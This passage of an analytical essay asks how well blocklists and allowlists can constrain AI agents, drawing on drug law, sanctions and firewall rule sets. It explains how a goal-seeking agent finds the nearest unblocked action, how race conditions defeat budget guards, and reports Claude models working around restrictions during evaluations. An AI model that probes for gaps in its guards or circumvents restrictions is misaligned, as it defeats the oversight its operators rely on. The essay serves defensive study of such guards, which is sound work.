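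|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up all disclosures so far | 0 of 60 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between 22 and 20. The guard that kept a total stopped every excess and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. The task was synthetic, though, and the successful guard already had the right limit, which somebody in a real firm would have to set. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any condition, so the damage from a gap in the guard also depends on the agent.

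Keeping a running total is harder when several agents act at once. Wei and Xiong (2026) note in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that if two agents each have permission for one purchase, they will make two. A shared budget may not solve the problem. Peng and Wu (2026) give an example in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to transfer one more. If the guard checks both requests before either transfer goes through, it approves both, and the team spends 11 credits in total.

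Peng and Wu tested this with 256 scripted transfers and a budget for only 50. With guards that checked the total in one step and left the transfer to another, 79 to 81 transfers went through on average. Exactly 50 went through when the check and the transfer were a single step that no other transfer could interrupt. The test used no AI model because the error comes from timing alone.

### Guards that do not have to decide everything

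A firm can avoid the problem Rice's theorem describes by giving its agent tools like `pay`, whose parameters are names, numbers and dates, and no tool that runs scripts. If the agent needs scripts, the firm can require a restricted language with no loops or other repetition, so that every script finishes. Some languages for writing the guard's own rules, such as Amazon's Cedar, also leave out loops, which makes the rules easier to analyse but does not help the guard predict what an unrestricted script will do.

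A guard can also refuse everything that it cannot show to be harmless. Schneider notes that a guard that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, although it may stop harmless programs too. In the extreme case, it refuses everything. For the bookkeeping agent, a guard might refuse any script with access to the payment tool. This would still allow scripts that only add up figures, but it would block a legitimate script that pays all 40 suppliers.

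If scripts are unrestricted, any rulebook that certifies no harmful scripts must also block some harmless ones. Suppose a rulebook could certify every harmless script and no harmful ones. Someone could then run any script on a test copy of the accounts while a second program searched through all the certificates the rulebook allows. Eventually either the script would pay the stranger or the search would find its certificate. This would decide whether any given script is harmful, a question Rice proved undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) takes its title from a result of this kind.

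The number of false blocks depends on how fully the guard's model covers the agent's tools. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks tool calls against formally verified rules. In one group of tests, it stopped 24,461 calls, including 3,187 in a category for tools whose effects its model did not fully cover. Some of those 3,187 calls may have been harmful, so they can't all be counted as false blocks.

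Wei and Xiong propose another approach, in which an agent's permission states the effects it may have, such as how much money it may spend or who may receive which data, instead of listing the tools it may use. Each tool then needs an accurate description of its effects, which someone must recheck whenever the tool changes. Wei and Xiong prove that their checks are reliable if these descriptions are true, but they have not yet measured how the scheme performs in use.

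For the bookkeeping agent, one such rule could cover all three ways of losing the 6,000 euros. Just before any money leaves, the guard would compare the receiving account number with the numbers that the 40 suppliers have confirmed by telephone. This would block a single large payment to the stranger, several small ones, or a payment based on an altered record. The rule is again an allowlist, and the firm would have to keep the numbers up to date. The rule would not stop a supplier from passing the money on to a stranger, because that happens after the money has left the firm's account.

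## What happens when someone looks for the gaps

Premise 4 is that the agent, or an adversary, will find the harmful actions that the rules leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known argument for it in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The article describes a program that searches for the action that best serves its goal. If the programmers dislike the action it chooses and add a penalty for it, the program may next choose the most similar action that the penalty does not cover.

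The program scores actions by their payoff and picks the highest-scoring one that isn't blocked. Blocking an action doesn't change any of the scores. Similar actions usually score well for the same reasons, so the program tends to pick one of them next.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, then the other drugs on the official schedules, then mind-altering drugs in general, and then indirect ways of supplying them. After each change, the AI turns to something just outside the latest penalty. Eventually it goes back to helping with the rubbish and the problem seems solved, until the AI becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains directly, which none of the penalties covers.

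The argument depends on three conditions. The program must be searching for a way to meet a goal, so that when one way is blocked it may find another. The domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can be sure they have described every relevant action close to the blocked one. And the program must lack an exact specification of what people value in that domain.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is not a rich domain. A program barred from the centre cannot find another square that works almost like the centre but falls outside the definition, as anyone can confirm by checking all nine squares. Chess is much richer, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not have to keep correcting how it evaluates positions. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an early, weak chess program that for some reason keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers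 forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge instead.

A domain can be large without being rich. The bookkeeping agent's domain is huge but simple as long as `pay` is its only tool. It becomes rich when the agent can also edit supplier records or run scripts, because the owner can no longer be sure they have thought of every action close to a blocked payment.

### Christiano's reply

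Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments, agreeing with most of the argument but treating it as a problem for one kind of design rather than for the prospects of aligned AI in general. That design maximises an explicit goal, minus a few bad solutions that someone has ruled out by hand. Christiano wrote that it "looks totally doomed" for many reasons and thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a system.

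Yudkowsky answered that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will pick the highest-scoring option from a rich set of possibilities. He expected they would. Christiano's likely counterexample was the approval agent, which takes whichever action a human overseer would rate most highly, instead of working towards an outcome. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also maximise something once somebody worked out the details. An agent that searches hard for high ratings might, for instance, find actions that look good to the overseer but are not.

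Christiano's reply gives little reassurance to a firm that relies on a blocklist, because a blocklist is itself a set of exclusions written by hand. But it does make premise 4 depend on the agent, since how hard the agent searches and what it is searching for determine how much a gap matters.

### Thirty-nine harmful actions out of forty

Suppose an agent always takes the available action with the highest reward. It has 1,000 possible actions, and the 40 with the highest rewards are harmful. If its owner finds and blocks 39 of those 40, the agent still does harm every time, because the remaining harmful action has a higher reward than any of the 960 harmless ones.

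An agent that chooses at random used to do harm 4% of the time. With the list in place, it has 961 permitted actions, one of them harmful, so it does harm about 0.1% of the time. The list makes this agent 38 times safer, but it doesn't make an agent that looks for the gap any safer.

Many agents will fall between these extremes. A simple model is an agent that draws k permitted actions at random and takes the best one. With the blocklist in place, it does harm whenever the remaining harmful action is among the k, which has probability k/961.

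| Actions compared before choosing | Harm without the list | Harm with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The list keeps most of its benefit when an agent compares ten actions, reducing harm by a factor of about 32. At 100 actions, the factor is below ten. The formula also covers an outsider who tries k different permitted actions, hoping that one does damage. A firm that judges its blocklist by how well it stops accidents will therefore overestimate how well it stops a determined search.

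The example assumes that the harmful actions are also the ones with the highest payoffs. If the 40 harmful actions were scattered at random through the ranking, the maximiser would have a 4% chance of doing harm without the list and a 0.1% chance with it, the same as the random agent. Premise 4 therefore needs a link between payoff and harm, which the way a firm scores its agent can create. If the bookkeeping agent earns points only for invoices settled quickly, every check that causes a delay lowers its score, and the payments that avoid checks score best.

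Ties aside, a blocklist stops a maximiser from doing harm exactly when every harmful action it misses scores lower than the best harmless action it permits. The owner can therefore also make progress by improving the harmless options, for example by giving the agent a tool for asking the owner questions and scoring a question as highly as a completed task. But if asking scores higher than any payment, a maximiser will ask about every invoice.

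The owner might instead start with an empty list and add a rule after each harmful action. The maximiser would take each of the 40 harmful actions once, so after 40 rules it would do no more harm. The random agent would need about 4,150 actions on average to find all 40, including 961 to find the last one. A hard search is therefore an efficient way to test a blocklist, if someone can run it on a copy of the accounts, where it does no real harm.

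This kind of testing finishes only if the set of actions stays fixed, and in Yudkowsky's story it keeps growing. Finding a gap in live operation also doesn't help if the action that reveals it empties the account. The firm can't use the Good–Turing estimate to tell how far it still has to go, because that estimate relies on future incidents resembling past ones.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example from a naval wargame. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko generated strategies for the game, and the rules changed in response. According to the comment, Eurisko then found a strategy close to the one the new rules had excluded, and this happened several times. The example fits the argument because Eurisko was searching for winning fleets and the game had more possible strategies than the rule writers could check.

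### Drug laws that name molecules

Yudkowsky also argues from human behaviour, though he admits that people who obey the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. When lawmakers ban a profitable practice, people very often switch to a similar one that barely stays within the letter of the law. Drug control is a good test of this because governments have written their rules in several different forms.

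A drug schedule is a list of controlled substances. If it names individual molecules, it doesn't cover a slightly different molecule until somebody adds it. Molecules, like payments, are combinations of parts, so the number of possible variants multiplies.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counts new psychoactive substances, most of which the international drug treaties did not cover when they appeared. It had received reports of 1,396 such substances by October 2025 (UNODC, 2025) and 1,525 by August 2026 (UNODC, 2026). A new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market (UNODC, 2026). The growth has been uneven. The number of substances reported for the first time reached a ten-year low in 2022, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 118.

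These counts do not show why the new drugs appeared, since producers may also want something cheaper or stronger. But the *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), describes a "reactive replacement strategy" in which producers switch to newer drugs and ingredients to avoid legal restrictions. After countries agreed to control HHC, a semi-synthetic relative of the active ingredient in cannabis, other semi-synthetic versions became widely available. Some producers also use ingredients that were designed to fall outside the controls and usually have no known legitimate use.

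Better evidence comes from governments that changed the form of the rule. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, which came into force in May 2016, banned the supply of most mind-altering substances, with exemptions such as alcohol and caffeine. Shops could no longer stay legal by selling a molecule that no schedule named. Open sales in high-street shops had largely ended by the time the government reviewed the act in November 2018, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of 'legal highs' move to streets following head shop closures*. According to UNODC's summary, the review found that use among adults had fallen considerably, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 were taking these drugs.

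But street dealers took over part of the trade, and new substances continued to appear. Transform, which campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, argued in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and lawmakers had continued. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* warned that the act's effects are difficult to prove because the ban covered the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group.

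The shops and the dealers responded differently, which matters for premise 4. The shops had been looking for gaps because they wanted to trade legally, so most of them stopped once the law left none, while the dealers had never depended on gaps.

The United States made a similar change for chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller that US law already controlled by name. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration placed a whole class of them under temporary control, as the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) explains. Congress extended the order several times and made the control permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*.

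*Synthetic Opioids*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that under the broader rule, law enforcement encountered fewer fentanyl variants not individually named in any schedule. Officials told the GAO that people now had less reason to invent new variants, but the GAO did not establish what caused the decrease. The report also noted that the class could include substances with undiscovered medical uses. If so, the rule blocks some useful substances as well as missing fewer harmful ones.

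Closing this gap did not shrink the wider problem. The federal sentencing figures reproduced by the Congressional Research Service include two cases involving the newly controlled class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, the last year with data for that class. Cases involving fentanyl itself rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. Traffickers evidently did not need an unlisted variant, because they were willing to risk selling the listed drug.

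A rule that covers a whole class can also lead people to look for gaps outside that class. China brought the nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, under class-wide control in July 2025. Laboratories then detected more of the orphines, a family with a different chemical structure, and UNODC (2026) considers the pattern consistent with "adaptive substitution". The Chinese rule cannot fully explain the pattern, because the most commonly reported orphine had been spreading since 2024. The British government's drug advisers now recommend a class-wide definition for the orphines too.

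Gaps in a software guard should be more attractive than gaps in a drug law, because a dealer can break the law and hope not to get caught, whereas an agent cannot carry out an action that its guard refuses. An agent set on its goal must therefore find a gap or give up. But drug producers look for gaps to make money, and an agent has no such motive unless its training or instructions supply something like one.

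### Sanctions on companies that no list names

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze and whom they generally may not do business with. Someone on the list may own many companies that are not on it. If banks only checked names against the list, payments to those companies would go through, and OFAC would have to add each company as it was discovered.

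OFAC deals with this by looking at ownership. Under its 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if people on the list together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. Blocked companies count as owners too, so if a listed person owns half of company A and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked. This one rule therefore covers any number of companies, including those that do not exist yet.

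An earlier version of the rule, in OFAC's guidance on the Russia and Ukraine sanctions, did not add different owners' shares together, so it had the same weakness as a guard that checks each payment separately. OFAC reversed this in August 2014 with its *Publication of Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property…*. *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes an example in which two listed people each own 25% of a company. Together they own half, so the company is now blocked.

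The 50 percent rule is short, but applying it takes more work than checking a list of names. A bank can look up a name automatically, but to apply the rule it has to find out who owns its customer, and who owns those owners. The same problem would arise for the bookkeeping agent's guard, because none of the five values in a payment identifies the payee's shareholders.

The test also depends on ownership, not control. If listed people control a company but own less than half of it, OFAC generally advises caution and warns that it may list the company later. Some programmes, such as those for Cuba and Sudan in 2014, had broader tests that could include control. OFAC has since issued guidance on sham transactions, in which a listed person transfers property on paper but keeps an interest in it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the guidance lists warning signs of such transfers, and OFAC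 reports numerous cases of them.

The test has moved from names to individual shareholdings, then to combined shareholdings, and then to signs of who really benefits. Each step brings the rule closer to what the sanctions exist to prevent, which is listed people getting the use of the money, but also requires more judgement. A computer can add up shares, but a person has to decide whether a transfer was a sham. The transfers confirm that people search for gaps in the rule, but don't show how often they succeed.

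### When a refusal carries information

AI agents sometimes behave similarly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and systems. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A collection of failures cannot show how often a model stops when it meets a restriction. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (single pieces of model output). At that rate, a million completions could include up to 100 cases. Most completions probably involve no restriction, so the rate among those that do would be higher.

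A low rate is possible because an agent can learn more from a refusal than that one action is blocked. A human bookkeeper whose payment of 6,000 euros hits a limit learns something about what the owner wants, and would normally ask before trying anything else. Developers can train a model to do the same, so that each rule also discourages similar actions that nobody listed.

Even a weak tendency to stop can make a large difference. Go back to the agent with 40 harmful actions at the top of its ranking, 39 of them blocked. Assume that it learns the rules only by trying actions in order of payoff, that it stops and asks with probability q after each refusal, and that the gap is equally likely to be in any of the top 40 places. The agent does harm only if it reaches the gap without stopping, which has probability

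(1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰) / 40q.

An agent that never stops always does harm. If it has a 10% chance of stopping after each refusal, it does harm about 25% of the time, and if the chance is 50%, it does harm 5% of the time. An agent that stops at the first refusal does harm only if its first choice is the gap, which happens 2.5% of the time. This is the share of harmful actions that the list misses, so for this agent, a list that covers 97.5% of the harmful actions prevents 97.5% of the harm.

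The calculation treats each decision to stop as independent of the others. A real model might stop reliably in familiar situations and never in some unusual one, in which case the average would be a poor measure of the risk. The calculation is also no help if the agent knows the rules in advance and can go straight to the gap.

It is harder to say whether developers can train this disposition reliably. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI could study enough examples of human corrections to infer ones that nobody has written, such as "Don't imprison small children". The post also warns that the AI might learn to manipulate the people who make the corrections.

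Yudkowsky doubted that examples would be enough. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes has an extremely complicated shape, and the same may be true of "the kind of thing the owner would not want". On this view, examples chosen by people would leave some directions uncovered, and the problem would return whenever the agent gained new options. Arbital therefore recommends that AIs work within categories of strategies that people have actively approved.

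This argument is somewhat weaker for today's language models, because they learn concepts like "poisonous" from a vast amount of human writing rather than from a few labelled examples. A model can usually explain why a firm would have a payment limit. But a model that can explain what the owner wants may still not act on it, and if it has learned human concepts imperfectly, it may have gaps that a search could find.

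Refusals are also ambiguous. If the bank rejects a payment because the bank is closed for a public holiday, the owner wants the agent to try again the next day. An agent that gave up at every obstacle would be little use, so developers also have good reason to train agents to persist. An agent can more easily tell whether to retry if the guard's refusal includes the reason, for example "daily limit reached, ask the owner" instead of "payment failed".

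None of this helps much when someone else searches for the gaps. A fraudster who sends the firm a convincing invoice may have tried many variations on other firms first. The bookkeeping agent sees only the version that breaks no rule, so it pays in good faith without being refused.

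## What firewall rule sets show

Outsiders constantly probe firewalls for gaps, and administrators have been adding rules to them for decades. Companies keep these rules secret, but researchers have studied some of them, and a few large companies have described what happened as their own rule lists grew.

### How a firewall reads its rules

A firewall typically examines five fields of each packet, which are the source address and port, the destination address and port, and the protocol. It checks them against its list of rules in order, and the first rule that matches determines whether the packet goes through. If no rule matches, a default applies. On the routers that Jayaraman and colleagues describe, the default is to deny the packet. By contrast, *Safely and Automatically Updating In-Network ACL Configurations with Intent Language* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Alibaba,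 gives examples of lists that end with "permit all".

Suppose a firm numbers its computers from 1 to 100 and uses three rules to control which of them can reach the accounts server:

1. permit computers 1–60
2. deny computers 40–100
3. permit computers 50–80

The default is to deny.

Rules 1 and 2 have a conflicting overlap because both match computers 40 to 60, but rule 1 permits them and rule 2 denies them. Rule 1 comes first, so these computers get through. If the administrator swapped the rules, the computers would lose access.

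Rule 3 is shadowed, meaning it never applies because earlier rules match all of its packets. Rule 1 covers computers 50 to 60, and rule 2 covers 61 to 80. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro, 2019) criticises an earlier tool for missing cases like this, where two rules together shadow a third.

A redundant rule applies to some packets, but deleting it would change nothing. Rule 2 becomes redundant only after rule 3 is deleted, because the default would then deny computers 61 to 100 anyway. If the administrator deleted rule 2 first, rule 3 would take effect and give 20 more computers access to the accounts. Deleting rule 3 and then rule 2 is safe, and leaves the single line "permit computers 1–60". If the default were to permit, rule 2 would be the only thing keeping computers 61 to 100 out.

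A rule can also have no effect because of another list. On Amazon's cloud, a packet has to pass two filters. *An Algebra for Two-Layer Cloud Filtering* (2026) gives the example of an administrator who opens port 22, used for remote logins, in one filter while the other blocks it. The rule looks active but can never admit a packet.

Overlaps are common in practice. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 access lists (the rule lists on routers) from a large cloud provider. It found overlaps in 69 of them, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps. One list that filtered traffic from outside had over 100 pairs of overlapping rules.

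On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists had conflicting overlaps between rules. Many of these overlaps were probably deliberate, such as a permit for one machine followed by a rule that denies everything else. About 18.6% of the lists had conflicting overlaps in which neither rule lay entirely inside the other.

These counts measure how often the order of the rules could matter, which makes adding a new rule risky. They don't measure how many lists did the wrong thing, because an overlap is not an error. If the owner of the bookkeeping agent used an ordered list and put "permit payments to Hartley Paper" above "refuse payments over 5,000 euros", a payment of 6,000 euros to Hartley Paper would go through. With the order reversed, it would be refused. The owner could want either result, and a reader can't tell which from the text of the two rules.

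Mondal and colleagues propose asking the user questions to decide where a new rule goes in the list. Each question shows an example whose outcome differs between two possible positions, and the answer rules out about half of the remaining positions. A new rule that overlapped with 100 others would need about seven questions. So far, their prototype can place rules only at the top or bottom of the list.

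### Wool's two surveys

Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, published what was, as far as Wool knew, the first quantitative survey of errors in working firewalls. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) covers 37 rule sets from firewalls made by Check Point, which various organisations supplied in 2000 and 2001. Wool looked for 12 errors that broke well-established security guidelines. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error.

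The second survey, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), covers 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for Cisco's PIX firewalls. This time Wool looked for 36 errors, most of which concerned incoming traffic. For example, 42% of the firewalls let outsiders reach Microsoft's file-sharing and related services, which several internet worms had used to spread.

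Wool wanted to know whether complicated rule sets had more errors, and so needed a measure of complexity that worked for both makes. For Check Point firewalls it was

complexity = rules × interfaces + objects.

An interface is one of the firewall's network connections, and an object is a machine or group of machines that the administrator has defined for use in the rules. Wool multiplied the number of rules by the number of interfaces because a Cisco firewall has a separate list for each interface, so a Check Point list converted to Cisco's format would appear once per interface. For Cisco firewalls, Wool measured complexity as the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for the standard lines in every file.

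A Check Point firewall with 79 rules, four interfaces and 572 objects, which were the median values in the survey, has a complexity of 888. Wool fitted a line to the results:

errors ≈ 8 · log₁₀(complexity) − 10.

| Complexity | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 22 |

Doubling the complexity therefore adds about 2.4 errors. Very few of the complex rule sets had a low number of errors.

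These figures count types of error, not faulty rules, so no total can exceed 36. A firewall with ten rules that let in any service from outside scores the same as a firewall with one such rule. Counting this way tends to flatten the line at the top, and the number of faulty rules could grow much faster than the table suggests.

The scoring also favours short lists that leave everything open. Wool counted a specific error only if some rule caused it without also causing a more general one. A firewall whose only rule permitted every service in every direction would have at most four errors counted against it, although it protected nothing. Longer lists can contain more kinds of mistake, which may explain part of the link between complexity and errors.

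The sample was not random either. The rule sets came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, some of which apparently felt their rules had become too complex to manage. Wool warned that this may have biased the sample towards complex, badly configured firewalls. Wool had co-founded AlgoSec, the company that supplied the audit software, and served as its chief technical officer, so Wool had a commercial interest in the finding that administrators can't manage complex firewalls unaided. The data are also more than 20 years old.

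Wool recommended adding a small separate firewall for each new part of a network, instead of adding more rules to the main one. The fitted line supports this only modestly. If a firm split a firewall with a complexity of 10,000 into ten with a complexity of 1,000, the expected number of error types would fall from 22 in the original firewall to 14 in each smaller one, and one error may be enough for an attacker.

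A change in default settings had a clearer effect. In the first survey, rule sets for older versions of the Check Point software had an average of 9.63 errors, compared with 7.17 for newer versions, which no longer switched on three very broad permissions by default. Administrators who upgraded an existing rule set kept the old permissions, which Wool thought was the most likely reason the improvement wasn't larger. In the second survey, which counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, newer versions did no better than older ones.

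### Lists that grew for years

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had an access list of more than 3,000 rules on the routers that connect it to the internet. According to Jayaraman and colleagues, the list had grown through several years of ad hoc manual edits. Nobody could make sense of it by reading it, and updates often led to errors and lost connections.

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes how the engineers shortened the list with SecGuru, the checking tool that Azure has used since 2013. They first separated out the traffic they understood. For that traffic they wrote "contracts", each describing a pattern that the list must permit or deny.

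Before each change, the engineers used SecGuru to check the new list against every contract. SecGuru turns the rules and a contract into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds a packet that breaks the contract or proves that none exists. Software developers call such checks a regression test, because they show whether a change has broken something that used to work. After each change, the engineers wrote more contracts to cover what they had changed.

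This brought the list below 1,000 rules without any major outage. The contracts didn't cover the traffic that the engineers hadn't understood, so the shorter list may have treated some of it differently.

eBay applied a stricter test to a similar list. Ceseracciu, in *Safe ACL Change through Model-based Analysis*, describes an access list with several thousand entries on the routers between eBay's site and the internet. The engineers compared each shorter version with the old one, using an open-source tool that looks for any packet that the two would treat differently. In one case they had merged two permits and put the result below a rule that denied a whole group of machines, which would have cut off one of the machines they meant to permit. The tool reported this before the change went live, and they moved the merged permit to the top.

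The engineers eventually cut the policy's size by 80%, and the time needed to make a change fell from months to less than a week.

Some forbidden sets need twice as many box rules with each added field, but these two lists were long mostly because staff had added rules for years and seldom removed any. The two cases therefore give little support to premise 2, since they show that long lists can often be made much shorter without a richer rule language. They do support the claim that lists take a lot of work to maintain, because both companies needed specialised software and a team of engineers to clean theirs up. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a company whose clean-up had caused an outage would have had less reason to write about it.

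### Why rules pile up

eBay's list blocked everything by default, so its entries were mostly permissions. Ceseracciu explains that an unused permission has no immediate effect on the site, whereas removing one that is still needed can break something. An engineer who isn't sure therefore has good reason to leave it alone.

This limits Saltzer's argument that people notice the mistakes in an allowlist. They notice a missing entry because something stops working, but nobody complains about an entry that should have been removed years ago, even though it leaves a way in for attackers.

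Complaints about a blocklist come from people whose legitimate traffic a rule has blocked. The administrator can delete the rule, narrow it or put an exception above it. Tian and colleagues report that operators at Alibaba would rather add a "permit" than remove a "deny". They also tend to write redundant rules because these are easier to understand. The operators receive hundreds of requests a month to open or close particular routes, so exceptions have many chances to accumulate.

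*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) measured something similar in public collections of detection rules, which search a computer's logs for signs of an attack. Rule writers reduce false alarms by adding exclusions, which tell a rule to ignore certain matches. These exclusions build up and tend to stay. Detection rules raise alerts and don't block anything, but an exclusion in a blocklist would work the same way. It would remove a false block, but it could also let an attack through if the attacker made it resemble the excluded case.

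Both allowlists and blocklists can become more permissive over time, because people complain when a list blocks them but rarely when it lets too much through.

### Rules that never match anything

Many rules also go long periods without raising an alert. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks. Its collection held about 290,000 rules, counting each revised version separately. The vast majority never raised an alert on the networks of two large customers over about a year.

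A rule that never fires may still be worth keeping. The attacks that most of the rules describe may not have occurred on the two networks. But a rule that has never fired gives its owner no evidence that it would work.

The rules that did fire produced about 30 million alerts, while the company reported 42 incidents. Rules that matched a general feature of an attack, in the hope of catching more variants, caused significantly more unnecessary work for analysts. Broadening a blocklist rule involves the same trade-off between missing forbidden actions and blocking permitted ones.

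EasyList, which many ad blockers use, is closer to a pure blocklist, because a browser loads anything that its rules don't match. The list grew from several hundred rules to more than 60,000 in nine years, and 90.16% of the rules for blocking web resources were not useful, according to the summary in *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019). The original study, *Who Filters the Filters* (2018), found that a small subset of the rules provided most of the benefit. The study's proposed way of applying the list made ad blocking on desktop computers 62.5% faster and kept more than 99% of the benefit.

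The blocklist was bloated but worked well for ad blocking, where a miss usually just means that the user sees one more advertisement. The same rules would be much less reassuring if a single miss could empty a bank account.

### Blocklists inside default-deny firewalls

None of this shows that allowlists do better than blocklists. The errors Wool found were overly broad permissions, such as letting any service in from outside, and on a firewall with default deny, a broad permission is a bad entry in an allowlist. eBay's list was also an allowlist. Neither of Wool's surveys compared default-deny firewalls with default-permit ones.

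One of Wool's 36 errors, letting outside traffic reach more than 2,000 TCP ports, bears directly on blocklists. According to Wool, this usually happens because the administrator has permitted all TCP traffic and put a few rules above the permit to deny particular ports. There are 65,536 ports, so denying ten leaves 65,526 open. One rule can deny a whole range of ports, so the rule language isn't the cause. The administrator has listed a few ports known to be dangerous and left the rest open, which Ranum called "enumerating badness".

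The same arrangement can exist inside a firewall that denies by default. The sample policy in Jayaraman and colleagues' paper blocks a standard set of ports and protocols, then permits all other traffic to certain address ranges in the data centre. The firewall blocks packets to any address the policy doesn't mention, but at the addresses in those ranges, every port missing from the blocklist is open. Jayaraman and colleagues say that broad permits with narrower denials inside them are common in default-deny firewalls. A firm can therefore have a default-deny firewall and still depend on a blocklist to protect the machines it exposes.

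The University of Utah decided to stop relying on a list of forbidden traffic. In 2019, its *Network News* quoted one of the university's IT architects as saying that "we block things we know are malicious", along with some wider ranges of addresses and protocols. A committee concluded that continuing this way was unsustainable because attackers' methods kept improving. The article also calls the existing policy default deny, so the university may have combined the two approaches.

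The University of Utah's *Understanding the U's default protect firewall policy* explains that by 2024 the university was changing its firewall to block all incoming traffic except to systems with an approved exception. Its director for enterprise security said that attackers had exploited unpatched systems because those systems were visible from the internet. The new policy would give staff time to find and patch such systems before attackers exploited them. Neither article compares the number of break-ins before and after the change, so it isn't clear how much harm the old rules had allowed.

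## Allowlists and default deny

The owner of the bookkeeping agent could replace the blocklist with a list of approved payees and a range of amounts for each:

| Payee | Smallest payment | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley Paper | €50 | €800 |
| Landlord | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| Electricity company | €150 | €600 |

The full list has 40 lines, and the guard refuses any payment that matches none of them. If Hartley Paper sends an invoice for 950 euros, which is over its limit, the payment fails, Hartley Paper asks where its money is, and the owner raises the limit. Because the owner's mistake was to set the limit too low, it causes a false block rather than a miss, and the supplier notices it, as Saltzer expected.

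The list still permits more payments than anyone could check individually. If the ranges span 500 euros on average and the agent uses one currency and one account, the number of permitted payments over a year is

40 × 50,000 × 365 = 730 million,

or 0.004% of the original 18 trillion. Some of these would do harm, such as paying the same invoice twice. But unless someone has tampered with the supplier records, the money can only go to businesses that the owner knows and can ask for a refund.

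False blocks may be frequent at first. Suppose the owner sets each supplier's allowed range from the smallest to the largest of its last 12 invoices. If the amounts vary without any trend, the next invoice is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 13. It falls outside the range if it is the smallest or the largest, which has a probability of 2/13, or about 15%. With 40 such suppliers billing monthly, the guard would refuse about six legitimate payments a month. Having to deal with these refusals will tempt the owner to set limits far above anything a supplier has ever charged.

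### Entries that permit almost anything

A short allowlist can still permit a great deal. If the firm adds `run(script)` to the agent's permitted tools, that one entry permits everything a script can do with the agent's access. In one experiment in *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off a tool for running Python because it would have given every agent almost unlimited capabilities.

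Wildcards have a similar effect in the permission lists of cloud software. A wildcard is a symbol that matches any name, so the entry `s3:*` permits all 106 operations on Amazon's storage service, including deletion. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source cloud applications. Together, the applications had 538,390 permissions, but their code appeared to need only 1,896 of them, or about 0.35%.

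A few very broad entries account for most of that total. The average application had 683 permissions, but the median application had nine and needed one. Just under half (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed. These figures depend on software that infers an application's needs from its code and may overlook some. Wildcards explain only part of the excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta calculated that even applications without them could lose 62% of their permissions.

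### Lists that people widen to stop complaints

One application in the study managed tasks. Each of its five functions needed only one permission, but all five shared a list of six permissions. The function for displaying tasks could therefore also delete them, and so could an attacker who took it over. Sharing a list saves the developer work, and 88.6% of the applications relied on shared lists alone.

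Complaints also lead people to widen lists. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) reports that administrators sometimes grant too much access when a legitimate user complains about being denied it. One of the main reasons is that the software's logs don't explain the problem clearly. If the guard's error message leaves out the 800-euro limit, the owner may remove every restriction on Hartley Paper instead of raising the limit to 1,000.

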